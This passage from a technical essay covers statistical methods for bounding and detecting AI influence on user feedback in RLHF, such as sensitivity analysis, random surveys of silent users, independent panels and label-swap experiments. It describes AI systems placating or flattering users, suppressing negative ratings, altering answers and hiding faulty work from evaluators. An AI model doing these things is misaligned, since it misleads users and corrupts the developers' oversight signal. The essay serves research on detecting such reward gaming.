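It fits naturally with inverse propensity weighting, because it turns each weight into a range:

1 + (1/p − 1) / Λ ≤ 1/π ≤ 1 + (1/p − 1) × Λ

The developer of the placating model would estimate p at 3.2 per cent for everyone and weight each rating by 31.25. The true weights are 25 for satisfied users and 50 for dissatisfied ones, which requires Λ = 1.62. That value allows weights from 19.7 to 50. Applying these limits to the 240 thumbs up alone gives satisfaction between 47 and an impossible 120 per cent. But the weights of all 320 ratings must also add up to 10,000 users, which narrows the range to 60 to 84 per cent. Statisticians call bounds "sharp" when they cannot be narrowed further without new assumptions.

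| Parameter | What it compares | Value needed for the placating model |
|---|---|---|
| Response ratio | Response rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users | 0.5 |
| e^δ | Odds of satisfaction among silent users and respondents | 0.49 |
| Γ | Response odds of two users who look alike in the records | 2.04 |
| Λ | One user's response odds and the estimate from the records | 1.62 |

A limit of 2 is a weaker assumption in the marginal sensitivity model than in Rosenbaum's, because two people can differ from the estimate in opposite directions. Published values of Γ and Λ are not interchangeable, and some papers use Γ for both.

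### Adding a limit for altered answers

All of these parameters concern who responds, and they take the recorded answers at face value. An AI that changes answers needs a separate parameter. Let q be the share of dissatisfied respondents whom the AI moves from thumbs-down to thumbs-up. The recorded thumbs down then come from only a fraction 1 − q of the dissatisfied respondents, and some thumbs up belong with them. Moving those back gives

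true odds = response ratio × [observed odds − q × (1 + observed odds)]

For the new model, this is the response ratio times 3 − 4q.

| Share of dissatisfied respondents whose answer the AI changes | Satisfaction, ratio 1 | Satisfaction, ratio 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 60% |
| 10% | 72% | 57% |
| 20% | 69% | 52% |
| 30% | 64% | 47% |

A ratio of 1/2 alone leaves a satisfied majority, and so does changing a quarter of the dissatisfied answers alone, but together they reduce satisfaction to exactly 50 per cent. A developer who tests one kind of influence at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a result is safe.

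If q has no limit, even the Manski bounds fail, because all 240 thumbs up could come from dissatisfied users and the lower bound would drop to zero. The problem would remain even if every user responded, as the earlier compliment example showed.

The parameter q can also represent hidden evidence, where it is the share of faulty work that evaluators approve because they don't see the fault. In both uses, q is undefined until the developer chooses a target preference.

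### Choosing a plausible limit

A tipping point of 3 is reassuring only if a response ratio of 3 or 1/3 would be surprising. Analysts can't tell from the ratings whether it would be, so they usually look for something comparable that they can measure.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensitivity analysis at the travel company Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether adding a product such as a taxi to a hotel booking leads customers to book more accommodation later. It could not force customers to buy extras, so it relied on records of more than 20 million trips. But loyal customers may buy extras and also return regardless of them, and the records only partly captured loyalty.

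For confidentiality, the published figures come from simulated data. The estimated effect was 0.123 further bookings per customer, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.107 to 0.139. The method uses two sensitivity parameters instead of one odds ratio. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in later bookings that the hidden factor would explain, and R²_D is the share of the average odds of buying an extra that it would explain. In the worst case,

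bias = S × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

where the analyst can estimate S from the data. The effect could shrink to zero only if at least one of the two shares reached 5.4 per cent, or 4.8 per cent after allowing for sampling error.

To judge whether that was plausible, the analysts measured how much the customer's membership variables explained, because membership resembles loyalty. These variables explained 11 per cent of the variation in later bookings but only 0.3 per cent of the variation in buying extras. A hidden factor of the same strength would leave an effect of at least 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling error. The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, so the adjusted interval just missed it, though it came much closer than the original interval.

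In the company's real analysis, a hidden factor as strong as all the measures of loyalty together could have overturned the conclusion. Data scientists and others who knew the business judged such a factor implausible and kept the conclusion. A sceptic could still disagree, but the calculation made it clear that the dispute was over whether so strong a factor was plausible.

A chatbot developer could use the type of task as a benchmark for Λ. In the MAR example, 20 per cent of coding users and 5 per cent of conversational users left ratings, or 12.5 per cent overall. Without the task type, the developer would estimate 12.5 per cent for everyone, and the true odds of a rating would differ from the estimated odds by a factor of up to 2.7. For a hidden factor as important as the task type, the developer would therefore set Λ = 2.7. Satisfaction may well matter more than the task type, since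 how people feel about a reply is one of the main reasons they rate it. A better benchmark would be more closely related to satisfaction, such as whether the program ran or whether the user had to ask again.

Experiments provide firmer limits. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a US job-training programme that assigned eligibility at random. They chose the smallest Λ at which the lower bound from the sensitivity analysis was no higher than the lower bound from the experiment. The equivalent for feedback is a random survey of silent users. The survey described earlier estimated satisfaction with the new model at 53 to 67 per cent, which implies a response ratio between roughly 0.4 and 0.7.

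Published figures suggest a limit of 2 on the response ratio is often too narrow. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployed system with 34 per cent approval and an estimated true quality of 83 per cent. If unequal response rates explained all of that gap, the ratio would be about 9.5. The 83 per cent comes from a statistical correction, so it is weak evidence for the exact ratio.

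### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Sensitivity limits can also guide training. Confounding-robust policy learning looks for the policy whose worst value is best:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π) over all feedback processes within the limit

where V(π) is the policy's average outcome. An earlier method, by Kallus and Zhou, searched for the worst case numerically. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, replaced that unstable search with a closed formula for the sharp bound under the marginal sensitivity model, and an estimator with the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones. Jin and colleagues derived closed formulas too, and their method works with standard machine-learning software.

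A method that cautiously allows for hidden factors can recommend a programme for fewer people or for more. In the job-training data, a method that ignored hidden factors recommended training for nearly everyone, while the robust method became more selective as Λ rose. In data on Head Start, a US preschool programme, the method that ignored hidden factors would have enrolled no children, while the robust method favoured those from poorer families with less-educated mothers.

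For feedback, whether hidden influence could change the ranking of behaviours depends largely on whether the limit varies between them. If every style of reply has the same observed response rate and the same limit of 2, the worst case roughly halves every style's odds of satisfaction, with a small correction for the people who responded. The order stays the same, so robust training would choose the same style as ordinary training. The order can change when some styles get more complete feedback. Suppose half of users rate plain replies and 70 per cent of them approve, while 3.2 per cent rate warm replies and 75 per cent of them approve. If the odds of satisfaction among silent users could be as low as half those among respondents, plain replies satisfy at least 62 per cent of users and warm ones at least 60.5 per cent, so plain replies are the cautious choice.

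The closest published application to ratings is in recommender systems. *PUID* (Li, 2026) limits the weight of each user-item pair separately and trains against the worst weights within those limits. The method predicted ratings better than existing ones in tests on three real data sets. In the simplest version, the worst case always gives every rating its largest allowed weight, because prediction errors can't be negative and the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. That makes this version less adversarial than its description suggests. Other versions, which compare errors with a second model's, avoid this problem.

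Li estimates the limits from the data by assuming that hidden features matter in proportion to recorded ones. The formula therefore sets a wider limit where recorded features predict exposure well, although Li argues elsewhere that hidden features matter less in such cases. Either assumption could be reasonable, but we can't tell from the ratings which is true.

### Influence at every step

These bounds deteriorate quickly when an AI makes many decisions in a row. Namkoong and colleagues extend Rosenbaum's model to sequences and show the problem with a simple example. A hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is good, and nothing anyone does can change it. At each of T steps, the decision-maker takes action 1 with probability √Γ / (1 + √Γ) if the hidden outcome is good, and 1 / (1 + √Γ) if it is bad. Among the sequences that consist only of action 1, the odds of a good outcome are

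(√Γ)^T = Γ^(T/2)

Suppose action 1 is a soothing reply that has no effect on satisfaction, and the chatbot is slightly more likely to give one to users who are already content. With Γ = 1.2 and ten turns, the odds of satisfaction among users who got only soothing replies are 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5, so 71 per cent of them are satisfied, against 29 per cent of those who got none. With Γ = 2, the figures are 97 and 3 per cent. A valid bound has to allow for these gaps, so it widens exponentially with the length of the conversation.

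Bounds stay useful if hidden information affects only one known decision. In a simulation of sepsis treatment where only the first decision was confounded, Namkoong and colleagues' method still identified the better of two policies up to Γ = 5.6. A cruder approach, multiplying or dividing outcomes by Γ, failed at Γ = 1.75. For processes that continue indefinitely, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the sharpest bounds the data support. But *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that when hidden factors persist over time, evaluation is far more difficult and existing techniques give extremely conservative bounds.

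Persistence is more likely with a chatbot. A user's mood or trust usually lasts for a whole conversation, and the chatbot can respond to it at every turn. It may be better to treat the whole conversation as a single decision with one limit, although the analysis then can't identify which turn mattered.

### When training pushes against the limit

In all these medical and commercial studies, the hidden factor was not shaped by training to improve the result. When an AI is trained on ratings, however, lowering the response ratio raises its reward, so the ratio is partly a product of training. A limit based on the previous model does not account for the new model's training. Even a margin around the old model's ratio of 2 may be too narrow. Applying a range of 1.5 to 2.5 to the new model gives estimated satisfaction of 82 to 88 per cent, when the true figure is 60.

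Changes too small to notice between one model and the next can also add up. If each round of training lowers the ratio by 10 per cent, a ratio that starts at 1 falls below 1/2 in the seventh round.

The parameter for altered or mistaken answers can also change a lot. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised approval of faulty programs from 30 to 48 per cent. Suppose evaluators approve 64 per cent of all programs and never reject a correct one. A developer who still assumed that evaluators approve 30 per cent of faulty programs would conclude that 49 per cent of all programs were correct. If the rate is actually 48 per cent, only 31 per cent are correct.

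Worst-case training against a fixed limit does not remove the incentive to placate users. With a limit of 2 on the response ratio, the worst case subtracts ln 2 from the log-odds of every behaviour, so placating users still raises the score by as much as before. To remove that incentive, the deduction would have to grow as the model's behaviour moved away from anything the developer had calibrated, and there is no established rule for how fast.

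A defender of the method could reply that a tipping point is just arithmetic. The gain from 43 to 75 per cent vanishes if the response ratio falls to a quarter of its old value, whether or not anyone trained the model to cause that fall. Manski bounds also hold under any selection, however well optimised, provided that the answers are right. This reply seems correct, so the weakness lies in the next step, when someone judges from past systems that a fourfold fall is implausible.

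Developers can at least calibrate again for every model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts econometricians, who work mainly with records of choices people made for their own reasons, with reinforcement learning researchers, who can generate whatever data they like in a simulator. Chatbot developers are in between. They can't control how people react, but they can randomise what the model does and whom they survey, which Booking.com could not do with its customers' purchases.

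### Use with reward models

This kind of sensitivity analysis doesn't yet appear to be established in reward modelling. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the research opportunities for preference learning, along with partial identification and explicit models of missing data. Partial identification means reporting the whole range of answers that fit the data, as Manski bounds do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work on preference learning for alignment that addressed confounding by features of individual users.

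Two related papers address parts of the problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward function that fits the feedback and optimise for the worst of them. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this approach to assess which of two policies is better. The uncertainty in their setting arises because the feedback contains too little information, not because an AI shaped it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses measurements from AI models to narrow the range of possible averages, with MNAR satisfaction ratings as an example. This could help with users who give no rating, but it estimates a population average, not a reward for each reply.

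A first application to a reward model would not need new theory. A developer could fill in the missing ratings under several values of δ for each style of reply, refit the reward model each time, and report the smallest difference in δ between two styles that reverses their ranking. To cover altered answers, the developer could repeat this with some thumbs up changed to thumbs down. Most of the effort would go into finding out which values of δ are realistic for each new model.

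## Detecting influence on feedback

A developer cannot determine from logged feedback alone whether the missing answers differ from the recorded ones. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every MNAR model of a data set there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data equally well. The two models can imply very different missing answers, but no test of the recorded answers can show which model is right. To find out, a developer has to collect some feedback in a different way.

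### Two explanations of one log

Suppose 1,000 users all rate a chatbot's first reply, but only some rate its second. Half of the users who like the second reply rate it, but only a quarter of those who dislike it do, perhaps because the chatbot has soothed them. The second ratings are therefore missing not at random (MNAR), because whether a user rates the reply depends on whether they like it.

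| First reply | Second reply | Second rating on record | Missing, MNAR explanation | Missing, MAR explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | Liked | 200 | 200 | 280 |
| Liked | Disliked | 50 | 150 | 70 |
| Disliked | Liked | 50 | 50 | 110 |
| Disliked | Disliked | 75 | 225 | 165 |

The developer sees the recorded ratings and knows that the second rating is missing for 350 users who liked the first reply and 275 who disliked it. The MAR and MNAR explanations both match these totals exactly. The MAR explanation assumes that users who gave no second rating liked the second reply at the same rates as those who gave one, which were 80 per cent among users who liked the first reply and 40 per cent among those who disliked it. Under this assumption, 64 per cent of all users liked the second reply, compared with only 50 per cent under the MNAR explanation.

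The proof works the same way for any numbers. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two answers and M the event that the second is missing. Any model implies

P(y₁, y₂, M) = P(y₁, M) × P(y₂ | y₁, M)

The data bear only on the first factor, because nobody sees y₂ when it is missing. The developer can therefore replace the second factor with P(y₂ | y₁, recorded) without changing the fit. That factor then appears in the probability of a missing answer and in the probability of a recorded one, so it cancels:

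P(M | y₁, y₂) = P(y₁, M) / [P(y₁, M) + P(y₁, recorded)] = P(M | y₁)

The chance of a missing rating no longer depends on y₂, which makes the new model MAR.

A survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence shows how much an estimate can depend on the model chosen for missing answers. Some people answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would vote. Nine models of the missing answers put the share who would turn out and vote yes at between 74 and 89 per cent. Four of the models fitted the recorded answers perfectly, and their missing-at-random (MAR) counterparts all gave 89.2 per cent, close to the actual result of 88.5. Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for making MAR the main analysis, but that support is weaker when an AI benefits from particular people not giving feedback.

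Developers can test some stricter versions of missing at random (MAR). *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) discusses one in which whether a value is missing may depend only on variables that are never missing. If ratings of two replies are both sometimes missing, a developer can check whether, among users whose always-recorded data match, those who disliked the second reply were more likely to skip rating the first. A link would refute this version of MAR, but the absence of one would not verify it.

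*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* suggests sorting conversations into finer topics and checking whether the corrected satisfaction estimate changes. If it does, the correction based on coarser topics probably missed some selection. A stable estimate does little to rule out selection, because finer topics cannot remove selection by satisfaction within each topic.

### Asking people who did not volunteer

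Several designs supply information that the logs lack.

| Design | What the developer randomises or adds | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random solicitation | Who receives a request for a rating | Whether volunteers differ from other users |
| Response instrument | How easy or rewarding it is to respond | The same, without reaching every silent user |
| Second rating | Who judges again later or with more evidence | Hidden faults and influence that fades |
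| Independent panel | Judges who have not dealt with the AI | Influence on the original users |
| Negative control | A rating that the AI's behaviour should not affect | Changes in mood, or hidden targeting |
| Policy comparison | Which AI version seeks the feedback | Steering of what the reward model learns |

The most direct way to detect influence on feedback is to ask people to rate randomly chosen items. In an online radio study by Marlin and colleagues, four- and five-star ratings were many times less common among ratings of randomly chosen songs than among the ratings that 5,400 of the participants had already volunteered.

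Marlin and colleagues also checked whether people simply rated songs differently in a survey. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song both in the survey and while using the service, and the two ratings generally agreed well. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from which songs people rated. The service partly influenced this selection by playing songs to suit its users' tastes. The researchers add that the comparison does not conclusively prove MNAR, because a model using more of the recorded information might still satisfy MAR.

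The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *WildFeedback* (2024), which builds training data from real chatbot conversations, found that users gave feedback more often when they were dissatisfied. A test should therefore look for differences in both directions.

*An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) describes a formal test. The developer follows up some of the silent users and adds their answers to the volunteered ones. A logistic regression then predicts whether each answer was originally missing, using the recorded features and the answer itself. Under MAR, the coefficient on the answer is zero. Following up only a fraction of the silent users changes the regression's constant but not this coefficient, provided that the developer picks them at random within a chosen range of the recorded features.

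In the earlier 10,000-conversation example, users who chose to rate the placating model gave 240 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. Of the 200 silent users surveyed, 119 were satisfied and 81 were not. The odds of satisfaction are therefore 3 among users who gave ratings and 1.47 among silent users. The log odds ratio is 0.71, with a standard error of 0.19, so if the two groups were equally satisfied, a gap this large would arise by chance well under one time in a thousand.

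In a survey of this size, the two odds would have to differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. When approval is around 75 per cent, detecting a 5 per cent difference in the odds would take more than 15,000 answers of each kind, yet a change that small in the response ratio could account for a one-point gain in approval. Noonan and colleagues show that targeting a small follow-up sample, instead of spreading it over everyone, can make the test more powerful. The targeting can use recorded features but must not depend on the missing answers.

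### Changing how easy it is to respond

A developer can also detect selection without contacting silent users, by randomising something that affects whether people respond but not how satisfied they are. Suppose the placating model's usual buttons get ratings from 4 per cent of satisfied users and 2 per cent of dissatisfied ones. In another 10,000 conversations, picked at random, the app shows a large request for a rating, and the rates rise to 12 and 10 per cent. Approval is 75 per cent with the usual buttons but 64 per cent (720 of 1,120 ratings) with the large request. Users in the two sets of conversations are equally satisfied on average, so the difference must come from who responds.

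The test does not detect the selection if the large request multiplies both rates by the same number. With rates of 12 and 6 per cent, approval would be 75 per cent in both groups. The request could also cause a false alarm by annoying people enough to lower their satisfaction.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, ran a test of this kind in a Norwegian survey about how the COVID-19 lockdown affected work. They offered randomly chosen groups different payments for taking part. The groups' answers differed substantially, and adjusting for recorded characteristics did not remove the differences. Government records covering the whole population confirmed that participants differed from non-participants.

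Higher payments raised the response rate but worsened the bias, because the extra participants were even less like the remaining non-participants. Reminder emails shifted the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. Chatbot users may divide in the same way, so a developer might learn more by randomising both the reward for a rating and the number of reminders than by randomising only one.

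The randomised feature also has to affect who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey that had randomised four features, including an advance postcard and whether a prepaid incentive was visible. Together they had no clear effect on who responded (p = 0.418). The researchers instead used callback data, which come from repeated attempts to contact people.

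### Asking again, or asking someone else

The designs so far show who responds, but they would miss a compliment that changes everyone's answer. A second rating can help detect this if the developer changes what people know or when they answer. For example, a random sample of people might judge a coding agent's summary again, half of them with the full log and test results.

The first half, which sees the same summary again, is necessary because some people change their answers anyway. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and everyone clicks the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. The first round gives 740 thumbs up. If those 740 users rate the same work again, 90 of them, or about 12 per cent, will switch to thumbs down even if the AI has influenced nobody. If 12 per cent withdraw their approval after seeing the same summary and 30 per cent do so after seeing the log, the log explains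 about 18 percentage points of the withdrawals.

Asking users to rate the advice again after a week can reveal influence that wears off, such as a good mood. But users may have learned by then how the advice turned out, so a lower second rating doesn't prove that the AI manipulated the first. Lasting influence will affect both ratings. The developer also has to choose the evidence independently of the AI, since an agent that writes its own log could leave out a fault it had already hidden from the user.

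An independent panel can judge work without having taken part in the conversation that produced it. Disagreement between the panel and the original raters is weak evidence of influence, because people often disagree about chatbot replies. Participants in *Aligning to Illusions* matched the existing labels in a public data set only 56.1 per cent of the time. A developer can instead measure how the gap between user and panel approval changes from one version to the next. Suppose users approve of 62 per cent of the old version's replies and a panel approves of 60 per cent, while for the new version the figures are 74 and 61 per cent. User approval has risen by 12 points and panel approval by only 1, so the gap has grown from 2 points to 13.

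Those 11 points could come from flattery or from the new version being better at remembering what each user wants. Giving the panel the user's goals and background would help separate these two explanations. The panel may also be open to the same persuasion. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies swayed people who were only imagining the conflict.

AI judges are no safer if they can see what the user thought. *Aligning to Illusions* had models choose between two responses, then told them the other one was much better and they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with clean data, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time.

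### Ratings that should not change

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. To test whether compliments make users rate more generously, a developer could randomise which users receive them, then show everyone the same prewritten reply on an unrelated subject. If the users who received compliments rate that reply more highly, their ratings of the chatbot's own replies are probably inflated too. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment is similar in that every group rated the same route in the final round.

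Ratings recorded before a behaviour begins are another control. Suppose users who later received an apology had already given higher ratings in the first minute. The apology cannot have caused that difference, so these users must have already differed from those who received no apology. This check needs no experiment, but it will miss targeting based on information the chatbot received only after the first minute.

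The same idea applies to testing reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, reports that reward models trained on users' thumbs relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the quality of the last response. They also rewarded polite goodbyes, because users tended to click at the end of a conversation, as they did with the hearts that Han and colleagues studied. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict ratings by recognising the task. The developers stopped using these models as direct optimisation targets and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

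A developer could test whether a user's expressed mood affects a response's score by keeping the response fixed and changing the user's earlier messages from neutral to delighted. The score should stay the same if the change has no bearing on what a good response would be. However, a negative control reveals influence only if it spreads to ratings of other things. A chatbot could persuade users that its own advice is unusually wise without changing how they rate anything else.

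### Comparing versions that seek feedback differently

Another test follows from the definition of an unriggable process, in which the AI's behaviour cannot change the average learned reward function. If two average reward functions are equal, they must give every output the same value, and therefore agree about the gap between any two outputs. For two fixed replies, A and B, this means that

E[r(A) − r(B) | version 1 seeks the feedback] = E[r(A) − r(B) | version 2 seeks the feedback]

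where r is the reward model trained on the feedback that each version collects. The test uses the gap because comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of reward. It uses the same two replies for both versions, since their own replies may differ in quality.

One reward model per version is not enough, because the condition concerns an average. A developer could divide users at random into 20 groups, give ten groups to each version and train a separate reward model on each group's feedback. Version 1 might request ratings at random moments, while version 2 chooses its moments. Suppose reply A is warm and reply B is plain, and the average gap between them is 0.2 with version 1 and 0.5 with version 2. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across groups, the standard error of the difference is

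0.2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.09

A difference of 0.3 is more than three times this, so it is strong evidence that the way version 2 seeks feedback influences what the reward model learns. It doesn't show that the AI planned that influence.

The developer first has to rule out the effect of sample size. Many training methods pull reward gaps towards zero when data are scarce, so a version that collects more ratings may produce a larger gap for that reason alone. Training every model on the same number of ratings, discarding the surplus at random, removes much of this problem. The two versions should also differ only in how they seek feedback, because better advice could legitimately change what users value.

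Equal averages don't rule out steering. Both versions might give the same compliments, or version 2 might raise the gap by 0.3 for half of users and lower it by 0.3 for the rest. Armstrong and colleagues require the average to be the same from every point in the interaction, which suggests a way to detect opposite effects that cancel out. The developer can assign the version after each user's first rating, then compare the versions separately among users whose first rating was a thumbs-up and those whose first was a thumbs-down.

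Even that would not catch the chess-playing agent that reverses its reward for every result of the coin toss, because the average reward never changes. Detecting this requires knowing the right answer in individual cases. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* recommends a small "anchor set" of interactions whose quality people have judged separately. These judgements need the same protection from the AI as any other feedback, or they may contain the same errors.

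### Corrupted labels and ordinary checks

People may not notice when the record misstates their preference. Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* adapted a psychological test of "choice blindness" to preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each made 20 choices between two AI responses. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to explain their choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four.

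This does not mean that 91 per cent of people had no preference. In about a third of the swaps, people's explanations matched the response they had originally chosen, while in about a fifth they clearly matched the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to classify. The page also showed only one response, without its original A or B label, whereas annotation platforms often show both responses. The experiment still suggests that asking people to confirm their recorded choices is a poor check, and that a form that asks for a second rating should hide the first.

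The study then swapped labels at random in Anthropic's public preference data and trained reward models on the result. It measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Halving that signal took 16.3 per cent of labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6 per cent for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of how often a model picks the preferred response, moved much less. Wu reports these drops:

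| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The Bradley-Terry formula largely explains why swapping labels can shrink the reward gap without changing pairwise accuracy. If people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. Swapping a fifth of the labels at random reduces A's share to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent and the gap to 0.75. Pairwise accuracy stays the same because it depends only on which option has the higher reward, which is still A.

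The weaker signal mattered when the study used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained with half the labels swapped made picks that scored no better than random ones under a model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for its picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

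Random swaps are also a mild test, because an AI's influence would probably favour particular behaviours. Swapping the 30 per cent of labels on which the model had the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than swapping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps. Systematic influence can even raise the usual accuracy figure. Suppose people prefer a warm reply 60 per cent of the time, but the AI's influence raises this to 80 per cent in both the training and test labels. The best possible accuracy then rises from 60 to 80 per cent, even though the labels are further from the target preference. Wu's accuracy figures came from unaltered test labels, which a developer may not have. Standard safety evaluations cannot replace such labels, since they missed manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

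Better statistical tests found the corruption. One test compared several models trained on corrupted data with several trained on the original data, and it detected swaps even at a swap rate of 10 per cent. This test needs trusted reference data, which a developer could build by soliciting some labels at random and showing the raters all the evidence. Production reward models are usually much larger than the two in the study and may tolerate more random error.

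### Auditing the conditions of rating

An AI can also influence feedback by affecting a rater's state of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026 version) proposes that raters under prolonged strain, for example from labelling distressing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. An AI could contribute to this strain, since it writes some of what raters read, but the paper is mainly about working conditions.

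Its illustrative calculations show why a larger data set would not help. If 20 per cent of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating reply, overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points. In an evenly balanced comparison, this adds about 0.12 to the learned reward gap. Shared conditions also make raters' errors similar. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

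An auditor would want records of each rater's hours, breaks, workload, access to support and past exposure to disturbing material, and of how tasks reached them. Preference data sets usually omit this information, and even rater identities are not reliably available. The paper suggests using timestamps to estimate session length, and the recent share of sensitive prompts to estimate exposure. An auditor could then look for preferences that drift during a session or change abruptly when the instructions do. Testing on more labels from the same workforce would not reveal the bias, because those labels would share it.

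The framework makes five predictions. The most direct is that preference for validating replies increases with exposure. Only organisations with rater-level data can test this. Another is that the validating style of finished models should be strong in response to prompts about grief or loneliness and close to normal for factual questions, which act as a negative control. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts in four categories and measures features such as how early responses validate the user's feelings and how often they move on to practical help.

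This plan has success thresholds but no results yet. The proposed pilot would collect 3,000 responses from three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a positive result would not link the style to raters' strain, because the stages also differ in their data and training methods. A company that employs raters could test the link more directly by randomising the order of their tasks and comparing their judgements of the same neutral replies before and after distressing material. Such a test would need ethical review and support for the raters.
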